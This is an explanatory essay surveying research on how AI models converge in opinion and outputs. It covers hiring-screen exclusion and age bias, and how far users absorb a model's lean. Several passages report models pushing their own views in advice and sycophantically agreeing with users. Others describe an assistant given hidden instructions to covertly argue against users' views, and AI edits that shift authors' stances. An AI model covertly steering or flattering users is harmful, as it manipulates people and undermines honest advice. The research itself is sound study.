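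On other subjects the companies' models differ more. In an experiment described in *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), researchers made six models choose sides on 220 contested questions, then asked each for advice for a user with a stated leaning. All six shifted their advice towards their own opinions, but by very different amounts. On public policy, the models differed in whether they went along with the user almost completely, pressed their own view, or took no side. So even if two models hold the same opinion, their advice may favour it to different degrees.

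### Open questions

Most questions people ask an assistant have no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists to score how similar two answers were, with 1 as the highest possible score. Answers from different models to the same request averaged 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models both wrote "sleek, without compromising".

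Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary even if they express different ideas. When they measured pairs of answers to the same request with different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lower end of the range between models. Some repetition remained after this correction, as pairs of answers from the same model passed a similarity threshold of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

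The critics' own data nevertheless show how similar the companies' defaults can be. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. Answers about time were among the least varied for the twelve subjects they tried. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might converge on it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to test this, but suspected that most of the "human" answers they received came from AI. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers were much more alike than people's.

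A study led from Copenhagen gives a more hopeful account of change over time. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models from four families about 155 topics in 200 different ways and split the answers into 70 million factual claims. They measured the diversity of each model's claims as

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims that make the same point i. Four equally common points give a diversity of 4. If one point accounts for 90 percent of the claims and three others share the rest, the diversity is only about 1.5.

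Diversity rose over three years in every family except Alibaba's Qwen, with especially large gains for Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. But GPT-5, the most diverse model, scored 2,621, while up to 40 pages from a Google search on each topic scored 3,110. The search was 18.7 percent more diverse, which makes GPT-5 about 16 percent less diverse. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) mistakenly gives the second figure as at least 18.7 percent. The true gap is at least as large as the scores show because the method underestimates the search's diversity, but few people read 40 pages on a topic.

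These scores measure variety within a model, so they don't show whether companies differ. Every company's model could make a wider range of claims and still lean the same way. Wright and colleagues did find one common lean when they pooled the models' claims and compared them with Wikipedia. For topics from five of eight countries, the models' English answers reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language one, and the reverse wasn't true for any country.

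### Where the similarity comes from

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can all pick up the same slant from it. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) raises the concern that training mainly on historical data makes models reproduce established views, which would fit a preference for existing policy. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) shows that models can readily pick up a bias from what they read. When researchers gave models papers about how people weigh losses against gains, the models' choices shifted to match the papers. They accepted 51 percent more lotteries after one paper than after another, and a study of fewer than 50 people influenced them about as much as one of more than 10,000. However, the models read these papers during the test, so the experiment only suggests what might happen in training.

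Post-training may narrow the range further. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict how people will rate an answer, then train the assistant to give answers that score well. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests and compared the average ratings with existing reward models' scores. The scores matched the ratings less well when people rated the answers about equally. A reward model may therefore score one of several equally good answers above the rest, and training will push the assistant towards it. If the companies' reward models give the same answer the highest score, their assistants will converge, though Jiang and colleagues did not test this last step.

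Developers may also train a new model on an older one's answers, either deliberately or by accident when those answers are mixed in with other text from the web. Jiang and colleagues suggest such contamination as a possible reason for the overlap between companies' models. They found that OpenAI's and Qwen's models were unusually similar to models from other families, as one might expect if other developers had trained on their outputs. But the companies keep their training data secret, and training on the same sources could produce the same pattern.

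These causes have different implications for competition. If the similarity comes mostly from public text, a new company that trains on the same text will add little variety. If post-training is responsible, a company could more easily differ from its rivals, because it chooses the raters and their instructions. And if models are trained on one another's answers, a popular model's lean can reach people who have never used it.

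## What shared screening does to job applicants

Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market of twenty firms, but real employers have shared screening software for years. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and colleagues cite estimates that more than 90 percent of US employers use algorithms to filter or rank applicants, and that one vendor, HireVue, supplied more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies in 2023. They obtained records from another vendor, pymetrics, covering 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information but could not veto the findings.

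### Games instead of résumés

Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games, which measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability, altruism and willingness to take risks. In one game, players pop balloons. For each client, pymetrics trains a program to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role being filled from random people in pymetrics' database. The program then scores each applicant's play from 0 to 1 and recommends applicants who score above 0.5.

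On average, 41.8 percent of applications received no recommendation. Some clients received grades on a three- or five-level scale instead of a yes or no. The researchers could not see what any client did with its results, but they treat a missing recommendation as a rejection because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, far too many for recruiters to read.

Most of these employers did not share a program. Only 42 programs served more than one employer, and very few applicants encountered the same one at two companies. But twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one tired or distracted session would affect every application pymetrics screened for that person during that time.

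### Rejected everywhere

About 84 percent of people applied to only one position. Of the 35,712 who applied to four, 10 percent got no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to ten, 4 percent (about 20 people) got none.

Some people will be rejected everywhere through bad luck, so Bommasani and colleagues compare these rates with a baseline that assumes rejections are independent. Suppose Dana applies to four positions that reject 30, 40, 50 and 50 percent of their applicants. Her baseline is the chance that four randomly chosen applicants, one at each position, would all be rejected, which is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 3 percent. Averaging this chance over everyone who made four applications gives the rate of systemic exclusion expected if rejection at one position didn't make rejection at another more likely.

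For every number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere they applied than would be expected if the decisions were independent. If every position rejected 41.8 percent of its applicants independently, about 3 percent of people with four applications and 0.02 percent of people with ten would be rejected everywhere, compared with actual rates of 10 and 4 percent. At that 41.8 percent rejection rate, ten applications through pymetrics protected people from being rejected everywhere about as well as slightly fewer than four independent applications would have.

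This doesn't prove that the software was responsible. As with hard test questions, a weak candidate might be rejected by most companies even if each company judged applicants in its own way. The baseline ignores this because it treats one person's applications as if they came from different people. People who find a job also tend to stop applying, so unsuccessful candidates are probably overrepresented among those who reach ten applications.

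The researchers also examined hiring without a common vendor, using the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues sent to 108 companies. The baseline fits these data well. It predicts that 33.3 percent of applicants would hear nothing after four applications and 0.4 percent after twenty, and the actual figures were 28.9 and 0.5 percent. The predicted and actual patterns did not differ significantly. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to centralised screening.

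That comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and colleagues generally didn't send exactly the same résumé to several jobs, so Bommasani and colleagues treated applications as one person's if they had the same name, sex, age group and a few other details, such as club memberships. Kline and colleagues had also made the résumés about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in ability that could make a real person fail everywhere. The baseline was therefore likely to fit whether or not employers had similar tastes.

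The test would also miss a small bias that all employers share. Suppose every employer contacts 25 percent of white applicants and 23 percent of Black applicants. After four applications, 31.6 percent of white applicants and 35.2 percent of Black applicants would have heard nothing. If the two groups were the same size, 33.4 percent of all applicants would have heard nothing, the same to one decimal place as if every employer contacted 24 percent of both groups.

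A simulation gives better evidence about the programs themselves. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 495 of its programs on the stored results of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and got usable results for 939. Each of the 939 received at least 52 recommendations, so no one was unsuitable for every position. Bommasani and colleagues then simulated people applying to more positions, but only ones that shared at least one applicant with the positions they had actually applied to. People would need 25 such applications to bring the risk of systemic exclusion below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the programs' decisions were independent.

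Everyone in the simulation makes the same number of applications, so people who stop applying after finding work can't distort the result, though differences in ability still can. The exact figure of 25 also depends on a few people, because 0.1 percent of 939 is less than one person. The applicant with only 52 recommendations would still have about a 6 percent chance of getting none from 25 programs picked at random.

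### Passing overall and failing by position

The researchers also looked for racial bias with the *four-fifths rule*, which US regulators use to decide which hiring practices need a closer look. The rule compares groups by selection rate, the share of a group's applicants that an employer selects. A practice has *adverse impact* on a group if the group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the most selected group's rate and the difference is too large to be explained by chance. If an employer selects 50 percent of its white applicants, it should select at least 40 percent of its Black applicants.

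The US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues tested pymetrics this way, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data. With all positions combined, pymetrics passes the rule, because its programs recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. An earlier study by the company had also found no cause for concern.

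| Group | Recommended, all positions | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |

When researchers test hundreds of positions, some will fail by luck, and these counts correct for that. Without the correction, 17.6 percent of positions would show adverse impact on Black applicants. About 60 percent of applicants didn't report their race, so the researchers expect they missed some cases.

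A vendor can pass overall and still fail at many positions because averaging across positions dilutes the bias. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply to each of two positions. The program for the first position recommends 40 of the Black applicants and 60 of the white ones, a ratio of 0.67. The program for the second recommends 60 of each. Together they recommend 100 Black applicants and 120 white ones, so the vendor passes with a ratio of 0.83, although neither program favours Black applicants.

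In an interview for Smith's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Sarah Bana gives an example in which the biases offset each other more, with a program picking too many of one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. She says this is roughly the pattern in the data. But the table suggests that the positions differed more in the size of the bias than in its direction, since only four showed adverse impact on white applicants. The racial gaps among the employers Kline and colleagues studied were similar in this respect.

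The bias was also concentrated. The 82 positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants. If their programs had recommended Black applicants at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 of these applications would have succeeded. That alone would have raised the overall rate for Black applicants from 52.5 to about 60 percent, slightly above the rate for white applicants. (The most successful group at a position wasn't always white, so this overstates how much of the gap between Black and white applicants comes from those positions.)

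"There is no causal evidence in our paper," Bana told Smith. She guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. Someone close to poverty, for example, may take fewer risks with the balloons than someone who has never missed a meal. She also points out that the programs learn from each client's current employees, who may not be a diverse group. Differences between clients' employees could help explain why bias varied between positions that used the same games. The adverse impact appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every program. In a study that the company funded, outside researchers had confirmed that it did so for the seven programs they inspected.

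Adverse impact is a reason to investigate an employer, but it doesn't show that the employer broke the law. The four-fifths rule compares whoever applied, whereas Kline and colleagues compared applicants they had designed to be equally qualified. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, and couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory program would have served the employer equally well.

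The rule may also lose its official standing. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines behind it rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. The department objects that they expose employers to liability for unequal outcomes regardless of intent, and so push them to discriminate by race. As National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains, the opinion doesn't change the law or end private and state claims. By October the federal employment commission had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

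Pymetrics falls between the cases of one AI and many people. Applicants played the same set of games from one vendor, but nearly every employer used a different program, and some of the bias averaged out across programs. Employers that all use one general-purpose language model can still give it different instructions and job descriptions, but they lose the variety of separate programs.

### Ten language models before and after post-training

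Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona tested whether language models from different companies would restore that variety. They compared each of ten models before and after post-training. The models have freely available parameters and come from companies including Google, IBM, Nvidia and Alibaba. All ten are small enough to run on a single chip, so they are not the most capable assistants.

In each test, the researchers gave a model a job vacancy and two invented candidates, and it picked one to interview. The details came from real data on vacancies and careers in 76 occupations that usually require a degree. One of the two profiles had eight versions, with a name that suggested a Black or white man or woman and a graduation date that implied an age under 35 or over 45. The researchers repeated every choice 20 times, half with the candidates in reverse order, because models can favour whichever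 name comes first.

Before post-training, the earlier graduation date reduced a candidate's chance of an interview by 2.1 percentage points on average. Post-training added 3.6 points to that penalty. The penalty grew in eight of the ten models, and all ten ended with one of about 1 to 13 points. IBM's Granite 4 went from no penalty to one of 10 points. The models' average preferences on race and sex were smaller and slightly favoured Black and female candidates, so a single account of "AI bias" in hiring would not fit both these models and pymetrics.

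The research institute AllenAI publishes versions of its Olmo model from several stages of post-training, so Bone and colleagues could look for the source of its penalty against older candidates. The penalty doubled from 5 to 10 points in the stage that trains the model on example answers, then barely changed. That stage also did the most to improve the model's choices, by making it favour candidates whose skills matched the vacancy. Other models may not follow the same pattern.

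### Agreement on merit and agreement on age

Bone and colleagues count a profile as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models choose its rival more than half the time. About 1 percent of profiles would meet that definition if a coin toss decided which candidate each model preferred, and about half would if all ten models had identical preferences. The actual rate was 5.6 percent before post-training and 17.3 percent after.

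Most of the increase in agreement between models after post-training doesn't come from demographic bias. With the effects of name and age averaged out, the correlation between two models' choices rose by an average of 0.377, while the correlation between their biases rose by only 0.092. Measures of how well a candidate's skills, job title and degree matched the vacancy accounted for 9.3 percent of the variation in choices before post-training and 16.5 percent after. Race, sex and age together accounted for 1.5 percent before and 1.6 percent after.

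Bone and colleagues therefore attribute most of the new agreement to better judgment of qualifications. That is likely, but the match measures leave most of the variation unexplained. The models could also share an arbitrary preference, such as one for certain universities, which would raise the correlation just as good judgment does.

The effect of bias is easier to isolate because each profile appears in all eight versions, so differences in exclusion between groups can only come from the names and dates. After post-training, exclusion rates ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent, averaging 20.1 percent for the older versions and 14.5 percent for the younger ones. If the older candidates had faced the younger candidates' rate, the overall rate would have been 14.5 percent instead of 17.3. The age gap therefore explains at most about a quarter of the rise from 5.6 percent, and general agreement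 between the models explains most of the rest.

Whether post-training made exclusion more unequal depends on the measure. The gap between the most and least excluded groups, which Bone and colleagues stress, grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points. But before post-training, the most excluded group was nearly three times as likely to be shut out as the least excluded (8.3 against 2.9 percent), and afterwards it was less than twice as likely. Post-training raised the risk for everyone, with the largest proportional increases in groups that had been relatively safe.

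The overall exclusion rate also depends heavily on how an employer uses the models. When the researchers asked them to rate candidates one at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rates for the eight groups rose from 0.4–0.9 percent before post-training to 47–55 percent after. Older candidates again did worse, but the change of format roughly tripled the rate for post-trained models. The profiles also contained much less than real résumés, just a job title, a degree and a short list of skills, and the study did not test any employer's actual hiring process. The finding that older candidates did worse is therefore more reliable than the 17.3 percent figure.

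### When the number of jobs is fixed

Neither study shows that shared screening leaves more people without work, because Hedden and Raghavan's reply about fixed numbers of jobs applies to both. In the test by Bone and colleagues, every rejected candidate has a rival who gets the interview. In the pymetrics data, four applications produce about 2.3 recommendations on average, whether or not the programs agree.

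A single recommendation may not be worth much. The average position would have had about 1,400 recommended applicants, so even with ten openings, fewer than one in a hundred of them could be hired. Losing one such chance does an applicant very little harm, but losing all of them for most of a year could do much more. Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence that long unemployment damages people's health and finances and leads some to stop looking for work. The pymetrics data don't show who was hired, so finding out whether that happened here would require linking them to later employment records.

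Older candidates lose interviews to younger ones, and people and models differ fairly clearly on age. If the age gaps among the employers Kline and colleagues studied follow a bell curve, roughly three in ten of those firms leaned slightly towards older applicants. An older applicant who kept trying human employers had some chance of reaching one of these firms, but none of the ten post-trained models favoured older applicants. The sizes of the penalties aren't comparable, because the employers were filling entry-level jobs and the models were choosing among graduates.

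## Whether users take on a model's lean

A screening program's lean affects an applicant as soon as an employer acts on the score, but an assistant's lean affects a vote on the bypass only if residents absorb some of it. Few experiments directly measure how much users absorb, because most report only how far users moved and don't place the model on the same scale. Many also test models that researchers have told to persuade people, which can have a much stronger effect than models whose ordinary answers happen to lean.

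### Models told to persuade

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, was one of two large studies of deliberate persuasion that came out in December 2025. It tested chatbots that argued for a leading candidate before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) summarises the results. Among more than 2,300 Americans, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

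*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later. It also reports shifts of 10 points or more on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The ballot measure is probably a better guide to the bypass vote than a presidential race is, because fewer people have settled loyalties on such a question.

In the second study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected nearly 77,000 responses from UK adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. The average version of the chatbot shifted opinions by 9.4 points, and the researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions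 would shift them by 15.9. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original effect.

In both studies the chatbots persuaded people largely by giving them facts. When Lin and colleagues let a chatbot use evidence, it raised the share of Canadians who said they would vote for Pierre Poilievre by 7.2 points, compared with 2.5 points when they told it to avoid facts. David Rand, a senior author on both papers, told Waldron that even arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". An assistant that isn't arguing for a side can mislead in the same way, because it still has to choose which facts to mention.

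These results are best treated as an upper range for the effect of an unprompted lean. The chatbots argued for one side as persuasively as they could, on a subject the researchers had chosen, with people who had signed up for a study. However, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. They therefore had more reason to be on guard than someone reading an ordinary answer.

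### Writing with an assistant that leans

People can also absorb an opinion from a model that never argues with them. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which more than 1,500 people wrote about the effects of social media. Those whose assistant suggested text favouring one side were twice as likely to write in favour of that side as people who wrote alone. Their own opinions moved in the same direction, and most didn't notice that the assistant was biased.

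*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Naaman and others, involving 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 participants wrote an essay on standardised testing in schools. Some saw suggestions of about 24 words each that favoured testing, and could press a key to add a suggestion to the essay. Others wrote without help, and others read a list of the model's arguments before they started.

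People who saw the suggestions were nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. That equals about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, more than the average shift in the *Science* study. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments. Even the roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted none of the suggestions shifted in the direction of the model's lean.

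The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote, and covered the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms and voting rights for felons. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. Neither experiment tested how long the change lasted. The researchers also told the models which side to favour, so these results don't show how much of a one-point lean writers would adopt.

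### Opinions and budgets

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested decisions as well as opinions. They recruited 299 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats, and gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them which.

In one task, participants used the model to learn about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About four in five began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6 percent asked for the model's opinion. Many still moved towards its side. On topics that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, the conservative model roughly quadrupled the odds of a larger shift against the topic among both Democrats and Republicans, compared with the neutral model.

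In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They drafted a budget, discussed it with the model and then submitted a final version. Democrats who used the conservative model moved about 8 percent of the budget from education and welfare to safety and veterans, and Republicans who used the liberal model moved about 8 percent in the opposite direction.

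The groups were small, with about 50 people from each party using each version. The biased versions were also much more opinionated than an ordinary assistant. On a standard political questionnaire, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76 percent of the questions, the conservative version on 6 percent, and the liberal version on none.

On the topics that liberals usually support, the neutral version also moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, so far that the liberal version had no detectable further effect. This could mean that GPT-3.5 leaned liberal without being instructed to. But plain information about housing might have had the same effect, and the experiment couldn't test this because it had no group that read about the topics elsewhere.

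### Models with no side to argue

*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) examined how models' own political leanings affect voters. It reports that three models consistently expressed views favourable to Joe Biden in conversations about that year's US election, whatever the participant's politics. After only five exchanges, participants leaned more towards Biden than before.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports a larger test with newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The researchers asked 4,088 Americans for their views on some of 65 policy proposals before and after a conversation with one of six models. The models were instructed to act as discussion partners, not to persuade. A quarter of the participants talked about travel instead, as a control.

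Of those who discussed policy, 44 percent said the conversation had changed their views. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.9 to 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This average counts movement in either direction, including the random differences that appear when people answer the same question twice, so the net shift was smaller. Hewitt and colleagues describe the models' influence as modest compared with that of models told to persuade.

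A shift in opinion isn't necessarily harmful. Hewitt and colleagues compared the shifts after conversations with AI to those in four *deliberative polls*, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses the proposals in small groups and questions competing experts. The conversations tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. If the polls are a neutral reference, at least some of the models' influence comes from informing people. This was only a tendency across many proposals, though, so a model could still push people the wrong way on any one of them.

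The six models influenced people in much the same way, with no significant overall differences between them. Splitting users among companies would therefore have done little to cancel a model's influence for these proposals.

Some of a model's influence may push users in different directions. After talking to the models, participants' opinions were slightly more spread out, whereas deliberation had brought people closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this may come from *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model that agrees with everyone pushes supporters of the bypass one way and opponents the other, so much of its effect would cancel out in a vote. But the difference from the control group was not statistically significant, and the researchers did not test whether sycophancy caused it.

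### Eight weeks of everyday use

All these experiments gave people a subject to discuss or write about. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* left the choice mostly to them. The researchers built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and 3,160 registered voters in three states used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a version with hidden instructions. That version argued against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.

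The other participants kept the ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI. The table compares the two kinds of persuasion. The third column of figures converts the second column to a scale from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the estimated effect on a vote to pay everyone $1,500 a month.

| Type of persuasion | Standard deviations | Points on a five-point scale | Points out of 100 | Change in hypothetical vote |
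|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, over eight weeks | 0.034 | 0.05 | about 1 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 | about 12 | 21 percentage points |

The hidden persuasion moved people about as far as the model in the bypass example moves a resident. The one-point change in the vote could easily have been due to chance. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

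One reason for the small effect is that UBI rarely came up. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and, after five weeks, added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant. Even so, 40 percent of the people whose assistant had the hidden instructions never saw UBI mentioned. If the instructions had no effect on them, the effect on the rest was about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The assistant could raise UBI only in passing and no more than once in a relevant session, so it had little chance to make a case.

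By contrast, a resident who asks about the bypass has already raised the subject. Before the main experiment, the same researchers ran a test closer to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a favourable account and others a balanced one. The favourable account shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Its immediate effect was about half that of the open argument about UBI, though the topics and questions differed.

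The hidden persuasion also differed from a shared lean in that the assistant argued against each user's view, pushing supporters of UBI one way and opponents the other. The 0.034 is the average movement in the direction the assistant argued. In a real vote, these opposing movements would have partly cancelled out.

### Whether a warning helps

Users might resist a lean if they knew about it. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, the strongest warning said that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party, and it made ChatGPT 28 percent less persuasive. A milder version that left out details about Sam Altman reduced persuasion by 23 percent. People who read the strongest warning wrote more during the conversation and argued back more. Both warnings worked better than a general notice that AI systems may be biased.

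General warnings can still help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that showing people a general warning before a model tried to change their views partly protected them.

In both studies the model argued openly for a position, so a suspicious user could dispute its arguments. In Williams-Ceci's second experiment with writing suggestions, warning participants about the bias, either before they wrote or immediately afterwards, did not reduce how far their views moved. Fisher and colleagues likewise found that participants who recognised their model's bias were no less affected by it, although those who said they knew more about AI were affected slightly less. Fisher's two findings are correlations, because participants were not randomly assigned to notice the bias or to know about AI.

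Users have to suspect a lean before they can resist it, so a small one is unlikely to produce even the partial resistance that DiGiuseppe and Robison found. Most people who saw the biased writing suggestions thought them reasonable and balanced, although the model consistently favoured one side. A user who knows only that a model may be biased also doesn't know which way to correct for the bias. If the model leaves a resident at 51, a fair answer might have left that person at 50 or at 52.

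ChatGPT was arguing for the view that most academic economists hold, so people who resisted it out of distrust kept more of their misconceptions. Even if every resident read a warning as effective as the strongest one, it would only reduce a 1-point shift to about 0.7 points.

### Uptake among forecasters

Researchers can measure uptake more directly in tasks where they know both the model's answer and the user's. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer on 33 percent of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3 percent of those where it agreed. That is substantial uptake, but people may change a quick judgment about faces more easily than a political opinion.

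Spiro looked for signs that people with much more reason to think for themselves take on a model's lean. His 568 questions came from Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' estimates of the probability of future events into a crowd forecast. His first analysis produced the correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors, which makes the three together worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

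The models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, since Spiro questioned them in 2025 about events going back to 2019. He flagged the 27 percent of questions that all three models answered correctly and with extreme confidence. The correlation was 0.78 without those questions, so leaked answers don't explain it.

For his second analysis, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He compared the last crowd forecast before November with the first one after 1 February 2023. Crowd forecasts had tended to move towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But both people and models tend to move towards the truth as evidence arrives, so he separated the two influences with a regression:

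change in crowd forecast = a + b × (outcome − earlier forecast) + c × (model's forecast − earlier forecast)

Here the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and c is the uptake. Spiro estimated c at 0.023. At that value, if the models' forecast were 20 points above the crowd's, the crowd would move up about half a point more than the outcome alone would predict. The estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.36, 95 percent confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073).

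This is weak evidence that forecasters ignored the models. If the true uptake were 0.023, a study of this size would detect it only 23 percent of the time. It could reliably detect only an uptake of about 0.06 or more. Spiro estimates that detecting the smaller effect would take around 500 such questions.

The timing is a more serious problem, because the later forecasts were made about two months after ChatGPT's release, when few people had built it into their work. None of the three models in the study was available then, so forecasters could have picked up those models' lean only to the extent that the first ChatGPT shared it. A null result from early 2023 is therefore weak evidence about people who now consult much better models every day.

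Metaculus users are also unusually hard to influence. Their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, about half the best model's 0.161, so copying a model would usually have made their forecasts worse. The site's crowd forecast is a weighted median, which would barely move if a few people copied an AI. Spiro says the important test is whether less expert users, who are more likely to treat a model as an authority, adopt its errors.

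### Leans that people already had

In Spiro's third analysis, the patterns of human and model errors across five topics had a correlation of 0.87 before ChatGPT. On technology, people overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25.0 percentage points and the models by 24.9. If people had then started to absorb the models' errors, the patterns should have become even more alike. Instead, the correlation fell to −0.28, and people underestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by 8 points.

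Spiro suggests that forecasters who knew about AI may have learned to correct for its overconfidence. But the later period had only 60 questions, including eight on technology and six on health, and a statistical test showed that the change could easily be due to chance. There is no sign in this result that people absorbed the models' pattern of errors, but it isn't enough evidence to conclude that they resisted it.

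Spiro argues that if the models did learn their biases from people, the main danger is that they will make existing errors harder to correct. Someone who overestimates how quickly a technology will arrive might change their mind after talking to a sceptical colleague, but consulting a model with the same bias will reinforce their estimate.

An experiment that measures opinions only before and after a conversation would miss this effect, because the user's opinion wouldn't change. To detect it, researchers would have to compare people who asked the model with similar people who asked someone else.

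## Whether the lean grows through conversation and retraining

A resident who asks an assistant about the bypass may then discuss it with neighbours and post about it online, and developers may train new models on those posts and on AI-written text. An experiment that follows one user through one conversation can't show whether the initial shift later fades or grows.

### Edits that change an author's position

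A model can affect these discussions without advising anyone. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models write social media posts from human-written texts on 13 contested topics. In one task the models improved existing posts, as a LinkedIn feature did for more than two years before the company dropped it, and in the other they drafted posts from a single sentence of argument. The researchers told the models to keep the author's voice and meaning.

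The researchers used text classifiers to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after editing. They excluded edits that reversed the author's stance, because few authors would publish them. Even with those edits excluded, Google's Gemma 3 shifted posts on every topic, towards "in favour" on all but atheism. Models from other companies mostly leaned the same way, so using a mixture of models as editors would not have cancelled much of the lean.

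Because the topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, part of this lean may be a general push towards enthusiasm rather than a political position. The classifiers might also score a warmer tone as a stronger opinion, and no human readers checked their scores.

The models' stated opinions matched their edits only roughly, with a correlation of 0.41. The models spoke favourably of atheism when the researchers asked them directly, but their edits made other people's posts less favourable to it.

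### How conversation multiplies a shift

To find out what such edits could do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted an equation that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Everyone starts with an opinion and, in each round, moves to a weighted average of that starting opinion and the opinions they see in other people's posts. The weight on the starting opinion is their *stubbornness*, λ. Someone with λ = 0.3 gives 30 percent of the weight to their starting opinion and 70 percent to what they read.

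An AI editor changes what they read. In the simplest version, it moves every opinion x part of the way towards a fixed point ν, the only opinion it leaves alone:

posted opinion = m × x + (1−m) × ν

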